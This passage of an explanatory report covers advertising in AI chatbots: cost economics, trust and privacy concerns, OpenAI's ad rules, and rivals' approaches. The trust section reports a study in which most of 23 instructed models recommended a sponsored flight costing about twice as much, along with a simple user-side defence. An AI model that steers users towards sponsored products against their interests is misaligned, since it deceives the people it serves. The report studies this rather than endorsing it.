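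In the model, cheaper computing makes everyone better off. The company supplies better answers, shows fewer ads to the middle group and extends ad-free service to more people. Its advertising income can still rise, because each remaining ad appears beside a more useful answer. In one numerical example, halving the cost of computing raised advertising income by about 3.6%.

### Trust and privacy

The main objection is that a company paid by advertisers will eventually favour them. dfewer argues in *Advertising Will Change AI* that ads add a second customer with more money, and that the developer will then stop shaping the tool to suit its users and start shaping them to suit advertisers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) compares the change with social media and notes that Sam Altman once called combining ads with AI "unsettling".

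Models can be steered towards sponsored products. Wu and colleagues gently instructed 23 leading models to favour a sponsor, and most recommended the sponsored flight even though it cost about twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* re-examines that work and reports a simple defence that worked on twelve models, a user request of about thirty tokens. Few users will know to make it, and Ji and colleagues cite a study in which people failed to spot sponsored recommendations in chatbot answers even with a disclosure.

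OpenAI promises that ads never influence ChatGPT's answers, and it labels the ads and keeps them separate from the answers. Lurie and colleagues confirmed this separation in the ads they collected. Advertisers get totals such as views and clicks, not conversations, and users can control how OpenAI personalises their ads. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that its ad test had not changed its measures of trust and that few people dismissed the ads. The company collected this data itself, when ads were new and ran only in the United States.

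OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August and now allows certain health and finance ads, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that the company has promised to always offer a plan without ads but has not ruled out putting ads on more of its paid plans. OpenAI also wants to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

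Commercial pressure works against the safeguards, because clicks from a card below the answer are worth little to shops, and putting the ad inside the answer is the obvious way to make them worth more. Rijo points out that this could make people trust ChatGPT less. An experiment by Qin and colleagues, cited by Ji and colleagues, found that trust fell even when an ad disclosure was attached to a product the user had asked for, because the AI seemed less neutral.

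Privacy worries could reduce ad income too. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, also cited by Ji and colleagues, 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation once ads arrived. People who tell a chatbot less get worse answers and give advertisers less information for matching ads to them. But 83% of the people polled for Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* said they would put up with ads in return for free access. Polls are weak evidence of what people will do, but the Forrester result so far fits ChatGPT's continued growth.

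### What the rivals do

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Its February 2026 Super Bowl commercials showed a fictional chatbot interrupting conversations to sell products such as height-boosting insoles, as Ungureanu describes. The promise costs Anthropic little, because businesses provide most of its revenue and it has far fewer free users to support.

Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). It does show ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. Google can earn from AI answers where people already expect ads, while using the ad-free Gemini app to compete with ChatGPT. It still limits the cost of free use, and in October it restricted free Gemini accounts to one small model, Flash-Lite.

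Microsoft puts ads in its Copilot assistant and uses the whole conversation to choose them. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps. If someone asks Meta's assistant about hiking boots, Meta can earn money by showing them a related ad on Instagram, without putting any ad in the chat. OpenAI has no social network or search engine of that size, so nearly all its advertising has to appear beside the answers.
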